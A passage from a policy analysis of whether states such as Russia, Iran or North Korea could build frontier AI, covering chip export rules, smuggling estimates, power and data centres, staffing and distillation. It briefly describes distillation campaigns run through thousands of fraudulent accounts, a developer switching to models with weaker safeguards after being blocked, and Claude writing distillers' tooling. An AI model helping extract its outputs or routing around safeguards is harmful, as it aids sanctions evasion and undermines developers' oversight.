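American export rules place China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Group D:4. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restores licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to both groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies with data centres in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

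India is in neither group and is not one of the five added countries, so its companies can buy chips without a licence. That could change quickly, because the Commerce Secretary can add any country that poses a similar risk.

The rule's main new restriction is on renting. Until November, a company from an embargoed country could usually rent time on American chips in another country's data centre, and many Chinese developers did. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies such companies with a "significant" amount of compute. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Dubai or Singapore, if their ultimate parent is in an embargoed country.

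The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so 760 of them reach the limit. The example training run would take about 12 years on that many chips. A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between several sites, because data centres that share a workload count as one. The rule also applies if an operator changes the use of its chips after importing them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

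A Russian company could therefore rent enough computing power for modest experiments, unless other sanctions prevent it, but not enough for a frontier model. Iran and North Korea are under near-total American trade sanctions and cannot lawfully rent even that much.

The rule relies on exporters and data centres to find out who their customers are, so a state could hide behind a front company. But BIS warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten those countries' own access to chips. A Gulf data centre that rented thousands of chips to Russia would risk its country's supply.

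### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

The largest known smuggling operations have supplied China. The most detailed study of them, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), makes two estimates of the scale of this smuggling, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from evidence of chips on sale inside China.

The diversion estimate starts from public allegations about 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The Supermicro co-founder charged in the case has pleaded not guilty, and the company does not face charges. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least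 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. It also assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of all diversion has been detected. The real rate is unknown, and the study gives two 90% ranges for it, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

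The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumes that most sellers handle between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. That upper limit is higher for April to July 2025, when the United States had also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China in those months. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, and scales up the total to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

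Epoch AI combines the two estimates and concludes that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate, partly because the method averages random draws from the two, so extreme values tend to cancel out. The two estimates also draw on several of the same cases. The lower end seems fairly secure because it is close to what prosecutors and journalists have already alleged. The upper end depends mostly on guesses about how often smuggling is detected and how much each seller sells.

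CNAS earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This is broadly compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 for the same year, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were recent models. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

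Customs records provide more independent evidence. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips, but a gap this large fits the other evidence. The 180,000 can't be added to the 660,000, because some of the same servers may be counted in both. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, also thinks that public records understate the total.

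The table below compares the smuggled total with other amounts of compute. The figures in the first two rows come from the calculations above, and the rest are Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days | 33,000 |
| A year-long programme around one such run | 40,000–95,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 |
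| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23,000,000 |

Smuggling gave China about as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, was using at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's. They were spread across many Chinese buyers, and their combined compute was less than half of what Colossus 2 now has on one site. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling will ever supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American companies.

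### Would smuggling work for a smaller buyer?

A smaller state's one-model programme would take only 6% to 14% of the compute that smugglers brought into China, and the Supermicro case alone allegedly involved more than that. Resellers charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the chips would cost about $1.1 to $3.4 billion. Russia could pay that easily and Iran with some difficulty. The $1.5 billion from North Korea's Bybit theft would cover the lower end.

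But China has advantages that these states lack. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dozens of dealers advertise openly and compete for customers. Because Chinese technology companies, universities and start-ups all want chips, a broker can buy a shipment before finding a customer. In Iran or North Korea, the government would be the only real customer, and a broker would have to trust it to pay.

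Failed deals would also hurt a small buyer more than they hurt China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an American case in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million and then another 500. Both deals failed, the first because of a supplier's compliance checks. In another case, 400 older Nvidia chips reached China, but law enforcement disrupted two further attempts. Such failures matter little to China as a whole because so many other groups are trying, but a state with two or three suppliers could lose most of its programme to one arrest.

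Smuggled chips also often arrive in small, mixed batches. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. That many is enough for a university or for inference, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of similar chips in one place, with fast connections between them. Nvidia says it doesn't service diverted systems. It has an interest in making smuggling sound futile, and the demand in China suggests that buyers there manage without its support, but they can draw on a large local industry of server builders and repair shops.

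Russia's imports of weapons parts show that a smaller state can smuggle electronics on a large scale. Gerut cites a Ukrainian government analysis that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American. Most were cheap, common parts such as microcontrollers, which are hard to trace because manufacturers sell almost a trillion chips of all kinds each year. AI servers should be easier to trace because they are expensive, far fewer in number and made by a handful of companies, but traders have shipped some to Russia as well.

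A lawyer told Gerut that American enforcement gives top priority to anything connected with China, so a modest flow of chips to a smaller buyer elsewhere might attract less attention. A state on good terms with China might also buy from Chinese resellers without building its own network, but it would then be bidding against Chinese AI companies for the same scarce chips.

Russia could probably acquire some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents over several years if it prioritized them over other uses of its smuggling networks. Iran and North Korea would find it much harder. All three would have to smuggle ever larger amounts to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier, and the risk of detection would grow with each shipment.

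### If a joint project tracked every new chip

Enforcement of export controls has so far been small for the task. According to CNAS, the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. The American government has since requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, enough to double its export-control staff. It has also pressed other governments to help. Fortune (2025) quoted Malaysia's trade minister as saying that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

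A joint project could go further and register each AI chip when it leaves the factory. CNAS proposes two measures that would suit such a system. Owners would have to report every export, re-export and sale, and software on the chips would let owners prove that the chips are not in a forbidden country. Stolen chips would still work, but inspectors would learn that a chip was missing within weeks or months, instead of years later from an indictment, and they would know who had owned it last.

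Registration would be practical because so few companies make processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Inspectors could also check whether manufacturers had registered all their output. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to calculate the memory, packaging and wafers needed for the chips sold and compare the result with the known supply. A joint project with access to company records could make this comparison much more precisely, and look for unregistered chips wherever the numbers did not match.

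Such a system would need China as a member. Otherwise Huawei's chips would go unregistered, and Beijing could supply them to countries outside the system. If China, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea all joined, the system would cover every major source of new chips.

Older chips would remain a problem for several years. The one-model programme would take between 0.1% and 0.25% of the world's stock at the start of 2026 and Nvidia's output that year combined. If owners had never registered their chips, nobody would notice that many missing. A joint project could ask its members to register existing chips as well, but some have already disappeared.

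Smuggled chips would matter less over time if members kept adding compute. If the total stock doubled every nine months, as quarterly additions now do, today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of it after three years. Under an agreement that stopped members from adding compute, the old chips would keep their relative value for as long as they worked. A smuggled stockpile would therefore be a greater threat to a joint project that only slowed its members down than to one that kept building.

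## Can it power and build the data centres?

Electricity is a smaller obstacle than chips for most of these states. The one-model programme of 40,000 to 95,000 H100-equivalents would need between 50 and 280 megawatts, depending mainly on how modern the chips are. Only North Korea would have serious trouble supplying that much. Matching the leaders' largest sites takes more than a gigawatt, and that figure is growing quickly.

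### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, but the server around it also needs power for processors, memory, fans and network cards. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for the equipment that connects and manages the servers. The result is 1.45 kilowatts of IT power, the power that all the computing equipment uses. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply this by about 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 elsewhere. For a newcomer, the whole calculation is:

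0.7 kW × 1.82 (server) × 1.14 (network) × 1.4 (cooling and losses) ≈ 2.0 kW per H100

The sites that Epoch AI measures give a rough check. It puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037. The table divides each site's IT power by its H100-equivalents, then applies the newcomer's factor of 1.4 to every site, although Amazon probably does better.

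| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | Site power for 10,000 | For 100,000 | For one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 servers, calculated | 1.45 kW | 20 MW | 200 MW | 2.0 GW |
| Colossus 2 (newer Nvidia chips) | 0.84 kW | 12 MW | 120 MW | 1.2 GW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon chips) | 1.27 kW | 18 MW | 180 MW | 1.8 GW |
| Horinger (Huawei chips) | 2.10 kW | 29 MW | 290 MW | 2.9 GW |

The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its power. A SpaceX stock-market filing is better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing gives 210 megawatts for the site's first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts a rack of 72 of them at 145 kilowatts. At that rate, 110,000 would draw 222 megawatts, which is within 6% of the filing's figure.

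Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2's for the same computing power. Tom's Hardware found a factor of 2.3 when it compared the specifications of Huawei's and Nvidia's systems. The one-model programme would therefore need about 50 to 110 megawatts with recent Nvidia chips, 80 to 190 with H100s, and 120 to 280 with Huawei's. These figures are peak demand, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity.

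### Which states have the electricity?

One gigawatt of steady demand uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The table compares what each state generates with the demand from 1 gigawatt and from 9 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030 if growth continued at its 2019–2025 rate. The national figures are rounded from official and international energy statistics, mostly for 2023 and 2024, and those for North Korea are South Korean estimates.

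| State | Generation (TWh a year) | Installed capacity (GW) | Highest demand (GW) | 1 GW as share of generation | 9 GW as share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,200 | 260 | 170 | 0.7% | 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 170 | 45–50 | about 30 | 5% | 46% |
| Saudi Arabia | 430 | 90 | 75 | 2% | 18% |
| Iran | 380 | 94 | 80 | 2.3% | 21% |
| North Korea | 25 | 8 | unknown | 35% | 315% |
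| India | 2,000 | 475 | 250 | 0.4% | 4% |

Russia, India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are short of chips but not of electricity. Each could run a gigawatt site on 5% or less of the electricity it generates, and some factories in the Gulf already use a gigawatt or more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the Maaden aluminium smelter in Saudi Arabia at 1.2 gigawatts and Bahrain's smelter at 1.6.

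The gap between installed capacity and peak demand overstates how much power is spare. More than a fifth of India's capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. Some of Russia's spare plants are old or far from demand, and the government has banned cryptocurrency mining in parts of Siberia and the Caucasus to save power. In the Gulf, demand peaks in summer, when data centres also need the most cooling. A single gigawatt would fit within these margins, but 9 gigawatts would take almost half of what the Emirates generate, so they would have to build many new power stations first.

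Iran is short of electricity as well as chips. In the summer of 2024 demand reached about 80 gigawatts, but heat, low reservoirs and ageing plants left supply well over 10 gigawatts short, and the authorities cut power to factories. The government could still run a 200-megawatt site by cutting off other users, since the site would need a quarter of one per cent of peak demand. Diverting a full gigawatt would be a much harder choice. The figures in the table predate the 2026 war.

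North Korea's power stations produce only about a third of what they could, because they lack fuel, water and spare parts. Running the one-model programme on Huawei chips at full load would take 4% to 10% of the country's electricity. A regime that puts its weapons programmes ahead of everything else could probably supply the lower end of that range. Huawei chips equivalent to a million H100s would need slightly more electricity than the whole country generates.

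### What sets the building time?

A state with enough electricity still has to deliver it to one place. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* names transmission lines, substations, transformers and on-site power as the main bottlenecks. In the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process, so developers often start with on-site gas turbines.

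GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and new customers can wait years for one. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. A big on-site plant also needs a big gas pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. By June 2026, the turbines at Colossus 2 could support about 900 megawatts.

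Cooling an AI data centre is harder than cooling an ordinary one. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack. Air can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so builders run liquid through metal plates on the chips and pipe the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 121 chillers. A project needs specialised contractors for this work, as well as a few thousand construction workers. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 people on site in July 2025. Once a roof is finished, Epoch AI assumes by default that installing and connecting the equipment will take another 150 days.

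GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. However, xAI, now part of SpaceX, reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. At Colossus 2, builders began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and the site had 239 megawatts of IT power within eight months and 946 megawatts within sixteen. Huawei's Horinger site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

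Countries without a frontier developer can build quickly too. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. But Malaysia could buy equipment and hire contractors from almost anywhere.

An authoritarian government also has some advantages over an American developer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes local opposition to a site in Michigan and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio. Neither would delay a project the Kremlin wanted. Such a government could also give a data centre the power supply of an existing factory. Russia's Bratsk aluminium smelter makes about a million tonnes a year, using roughly 1.7 gigawatts. Closing part of it would immediately free a grid connection and substations, although Russia would produce less aluminium.

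The leaders would keep building in the meantime. If the record for computing power at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, a state that took two years to copy today's largest site would open it with about an eleventh of the record at that time. Growth may slow, as the planned sites on Epoch AI's June 2026 list would take the record to 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which implies a doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the new site would still have only about a fifth of the record.

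Better chips have reduced the extra electricity this growth needs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, so computing per watt rises about 1.4-fold. A state under sanctions that could get only old chips would miss this improvement and would have to more than triple its data centres' electricity supply every year to grow as fast as the leaders.

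### Which parts do sanctions reach?

Sanctions cover nearly all the equipment but not the electricity, land or labour. Since 2023, American export controls on Russia have applied to every product in chapters 84 and 85 of the tariff schedule, which include gas turbines, chillers, generators and transformers as well as servers. In 2017 the UN Security Council banned the export to North Korea of all goods in the same two chapters. The American embargo on Iran also covers them.

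These rules matter less for power equipment than for chips, because more countries can make the equipment. China produces transformers, chillers and generators in large quantities, and its companies sell to Russia fairly freely. Large gas turbines are harder to replace. Russia makes a 110-megawatt model in small numbers, and Iran's MAPNA builds large turbines from European designs it originally licensed. Either country could also use existing power stations. Western contractors with experience of liquid cooling wouldn't take the job, so a Russian or Iranian site would probably depend on Chinese builders, with a construction time closer to Horinger's than to Colossus 2's.

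In Russia and Iran, sanctions on power and cooling equipment are more likely to raise costs and delay construction by months than to prevent it. North Korea has less money, fewer suppliers and a weaker grid, so a broken transformer or chiller could stop its programme for a long time.

### Can several smaller sites do the work of one?

A state that can't deliver enough power to one site could split a training run across several. In the simplest method, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then exchange their calculated adjustments to the model, combine them and start the next batch.

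Epoch AI estimated the network needed for an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the sites would have to exchange their results in less than a quarter of a second to add no more than five days to a 100-day run. That would require 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre carrying 6 petabits a second, about thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

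A smaller programme would need much less network capacity. Epoch AI's example model has 72 trillion parameters, or weights. A model with 2 trillion would need about 170 terabits a second to make the exchange equally fast, which four pairs of fibres could carry. NVIDIA has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Other methods work over ordinary connections because each site trains alone for many steps between exchanges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of one of them, Decoupled DiLoCo, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model did as well on standard language-modelling tests as one trained at a single site. Different generations of chips could also work together, each at its own speed, which would suit a state whose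 smuggled chips arrived in small, mixed batches.

The main drawback of splitting a training run across sites is that the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results for an earlier version of DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. To make up for this, the run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 50,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 33,000, and cost $240 million instead of $160 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a split across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and judges that a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford even a 30% penalty.

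Nobody has shown publicly that the low-bandwidth methods work at the frontier. By the end of 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 170 times less than the example run. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible, and mainly doubts that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. A government that already owned the chips wouldn't have that problem, but its engineers would have to keep a more complicated system running, with more connections that could fail.

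Splitting a training run across several sites would help Russia or India if they had enough electricity overall but too little in any one place. Eight sites with about 6,000 H100s each would need about 13 megawatts per site. Splitting the run would not help a country short of electricity everywhere, because the eight sites together would draw about 100 megawatts, compared with 67 for a single site. The extra 33 megawatts or so would be about 1% of all the electricity North Korea generates.

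## Can it find the researchers, data and methods?

Capable engineers are easier to find than chips. Russia, India and Iran train them in large numbers, and the Gulf states can hire them. Far fewer people have carried out a very large training run from start to finish, and nearly all of them work for American or Chinese companies. A newcomer can make up for some of this inexperience by copying others, but only while the leaders sell access to their models and other developers publish theirs.

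### How many people it takes

Leicht imagines staffing the $500 billion project with about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff, somewhat fewer people than the leading developers employ. The founders would get hundreds of millions of dollars each. The 3,000 technical staff would cost about $40 billion over four years, or $3.3 million a year each, because the project would have to match in cash what American companies pay in shares. Russia could hire 3,000 engineers at home for far less. They would cost $300 million a year if each earned $100,000.

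DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a much smaller team. The technical report for its V3 model, released in December 2024, credits about 200 people. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. A large country can evidently train such people at home, although DeepSeek could recruit from a much bigger AI industry than Russia, Iran or India has. At a rough guess, a programme built around one training run would probably need several hundred technical staff, including perhaps a few dozen who had run large training jobs before.

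Experience matters because large training runs often go wrong. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The example run uses 33,000 chips, so failures would come roughly twice as often. Engineers have to find the faulty chip or cable, restart from a saved copy, and decide whether a sudden jump in the model's errors will pass or the run has to go back several days. Researchers have to judge which results from small experiments will still hold at a thousand times the scale. Someone who has only worked with 500 chips won't have met most of these problems.

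Recruits from the leading developers also bring their former employers' methods with them. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and thinks it is the main reason no secret at the American companies lasts long, but expects it to become less effective because developers are separating their teams more strictly and AI systems are reducing the need for staff to share information.

### Where these people work and where they move

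Zeki, a company that tracks AI researchers and inventors outside China, counted 220,520 in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to ThePrint (2026). Most of them have never worked on a frontier model, so India's second place is a better measure of its supply of engineers than of experienced leaders.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, so arrivals a year earlier were still at more than half their 2017 level. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026). India and the Gulf may benefit as more young researchers stay at home or go elsewhere, but there is no sign yet that the people who train frontier models are leaving the United States.

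Russia and Iran lose many of their best engineers. Russia's digital minister told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year and not returned. The Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold its Russian business in 2024 but kept about 1,300 staff outside the country in what is now Nebius, which builds AI data centres. Iran's losses go back much further, and American surveys have found that about nine in ten Iranians who earn science or engineering doctorates in the United States are still there five years later. Russia lets IT workers defer military service to encourage them to stay, but neither government has much to offer engineers who already work in California.

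The Gulf states, by contrast, recruit from abroad. About nine-tenths of the United Arab Emirates' residents are foreigners, and the government attracts specialists with long-term visas and no income tax. Abu Dhabi founded a university devoted to AI in 2019 and hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that states with little existing capability cannot hire a research workforce on a national scale. That is probably true of most countries, but a programme to build one model needs only hundreds of people, and Abu Dhabi's institutes already employ that many.

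Foreign staff can also leave. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and many of those working for Chinese chip companies stopped within days. Countries in a joint project could pass a similar rule for their citizens working in the Gulf.

### Training data

Anyone can download most of the raw text for training, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, though cleaning it takes skill. Developers have to buy or make the material used later in training. This includes expert-written problems and answers, and training environments, which are practice versions of real software with a task to complete and a program that checks the result. Developers also use synthetic data, which is text generated by models and then filtered by other models or people.

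American developers buy much of this work from contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor, which would not sell to a state under sanctions. But such a state could pay its own doctors, lawyers and programmers to do it. If it wanted 100,000 tasks, and each took a specialist ten hours at $100 an hour, the total would be $100 million. That is less than the price of the example run, and Russian or Indian wages would bring it down a lot. Knowing which tasks to write would be harder. A useful task is one that the current model sometimes fails, with a checker that the model can't fool. Developers find out by trial and error which tasks improve a model.

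An isolated state would also lack records of people using a good model for real work. Chinese developers work hard to get them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) suggests that the electronics company Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its own model partly to collect developers' sessions, which it then replayed through Claude to make training data. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Iran or North Korea would have few foreign users, but might be able to buy from the same vendors.

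### What followers can learn from published work

Denain and Wu write that, besides copying a model's outputs, followers get ideas by reading papers, hearing rumours and studying how a rival's model behaves. Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering, but kept the details secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its method.

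American companies now publish less. AlgeriaTech, summarising the Stanford report, says developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how much data they use or how long training takes.

Chinese developers still publish a great deal. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company also published a technical report and tools for running AI agents at scale. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that other organisations can host and modify the model. A newcomer could therefore start from K3 and skip the most expensive part of training. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit in the memory of 35 H100s,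 although further training would take many more. Some Russian developers already build on Chinese models this way.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model". They cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. But a follower still has to obtain those methods, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that money alone does not buy the leading developers' accumulated know-how.

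### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model a very large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work or to write tasks for reinforcement learning. Distillation reduces the need for experts and engineers as well as for data.

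Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

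Distillation on this scale is cheap for a frontier programme. Even at a dollar each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost $13 million. Russia or Iran could pay that and could probably find resellers willing to sell to them, but they would still need chips to train a model on the results.

The savings from distillation are less clear. Anthropic says it takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but gives no number. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained through distillation. Both Anthropic and the American government have reasons to play down what Chinese developers achieve by themselves. China's Commerce Ministry flatly denies the accusation but also calls distillation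 widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Denain and Wu looked for the savings in company accounts. If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher, and Denain and Wu consider the result inconclusive. The test would also miss a follower that saved on both experiments and final runs. The accounts may also end too early to show the effect of distillation. They stop in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Z.ai, while NSA, CISA and FBI date MiniMax's distillation to late 2025 and say Z.ai had copied billions of tokens, or word fragments, by mid-2026.

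Kimi K3 offers some evidence on both sides. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But K3 ranked above Fable 5 on a leading coding leaderboard run by Arena, whose chief executive told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. It is hard to see how imitation alone could have put K3 ahead of Fable 5.

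K3 did much worse at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the program on about 20 of the tasks, while K3 did so on none. The Decoder suggests that weak results here and in mathematics could be a sign of distillation. Distillation may have helped K3 most with coding, where Moonshot had collected many examples, and Moonshot's own research may account for the rest of K3's abilities.

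An outsider that wants one dangerous capability might still gain a lot from distillation. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a developer reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. K3's poor hacking results suggest this effect has limits, at least so far.

Distillation works only on models that the follower can reach. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to American models that it thought had weaker ones. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. A joint project that kept its best models in-house would have a better chance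 of preventing it, because outsiders could neither train on the outputs nor see what the models could do, but the project would lose the income from selling access.

### AI systems as researchers

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, may ease the shortage of experienced people. Leicht says agents already do much of the daily work at the leading developers, including writing and running code, while people mostly contribute ideas and attend meetings.

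Followers also use AI models for research and engineering. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs. Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and advance its research on model design, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and to score and filter training data. A newcomer would otherwise need experienced engineers for much of this work. Open-weight models could probably do a good part of it too, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that a state runs on its own chips.

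Leicht's argument against following applies here too, because agents speed up research most for developers with the best ones. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models. Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and users abroad did not get Fable back until 1 July.

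Compute also limits followers, because an AI agent that proposes a hundred experiments a day needs chips to run them, as well as chips to run itself. A state with 95,000 H100-equivalents, the upper end of the one-model programme, would have about an eighteenth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That difference would matter more than it does now if good researchers became available to everyone as software.

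Agents could still let a state with few experienced researchers reach a fixed goal, such as last year's frontier or a particular hacking ability. They are much less likely to help it catch up with developers that have better agents and many times more chips.

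## How far could Russia get?

Russia already trains its own large language models with very little compute, and the best of them is roughly a year behind the leading American models. The AI chips that public evidence places in Russia provide less than 1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Who trains from scratch

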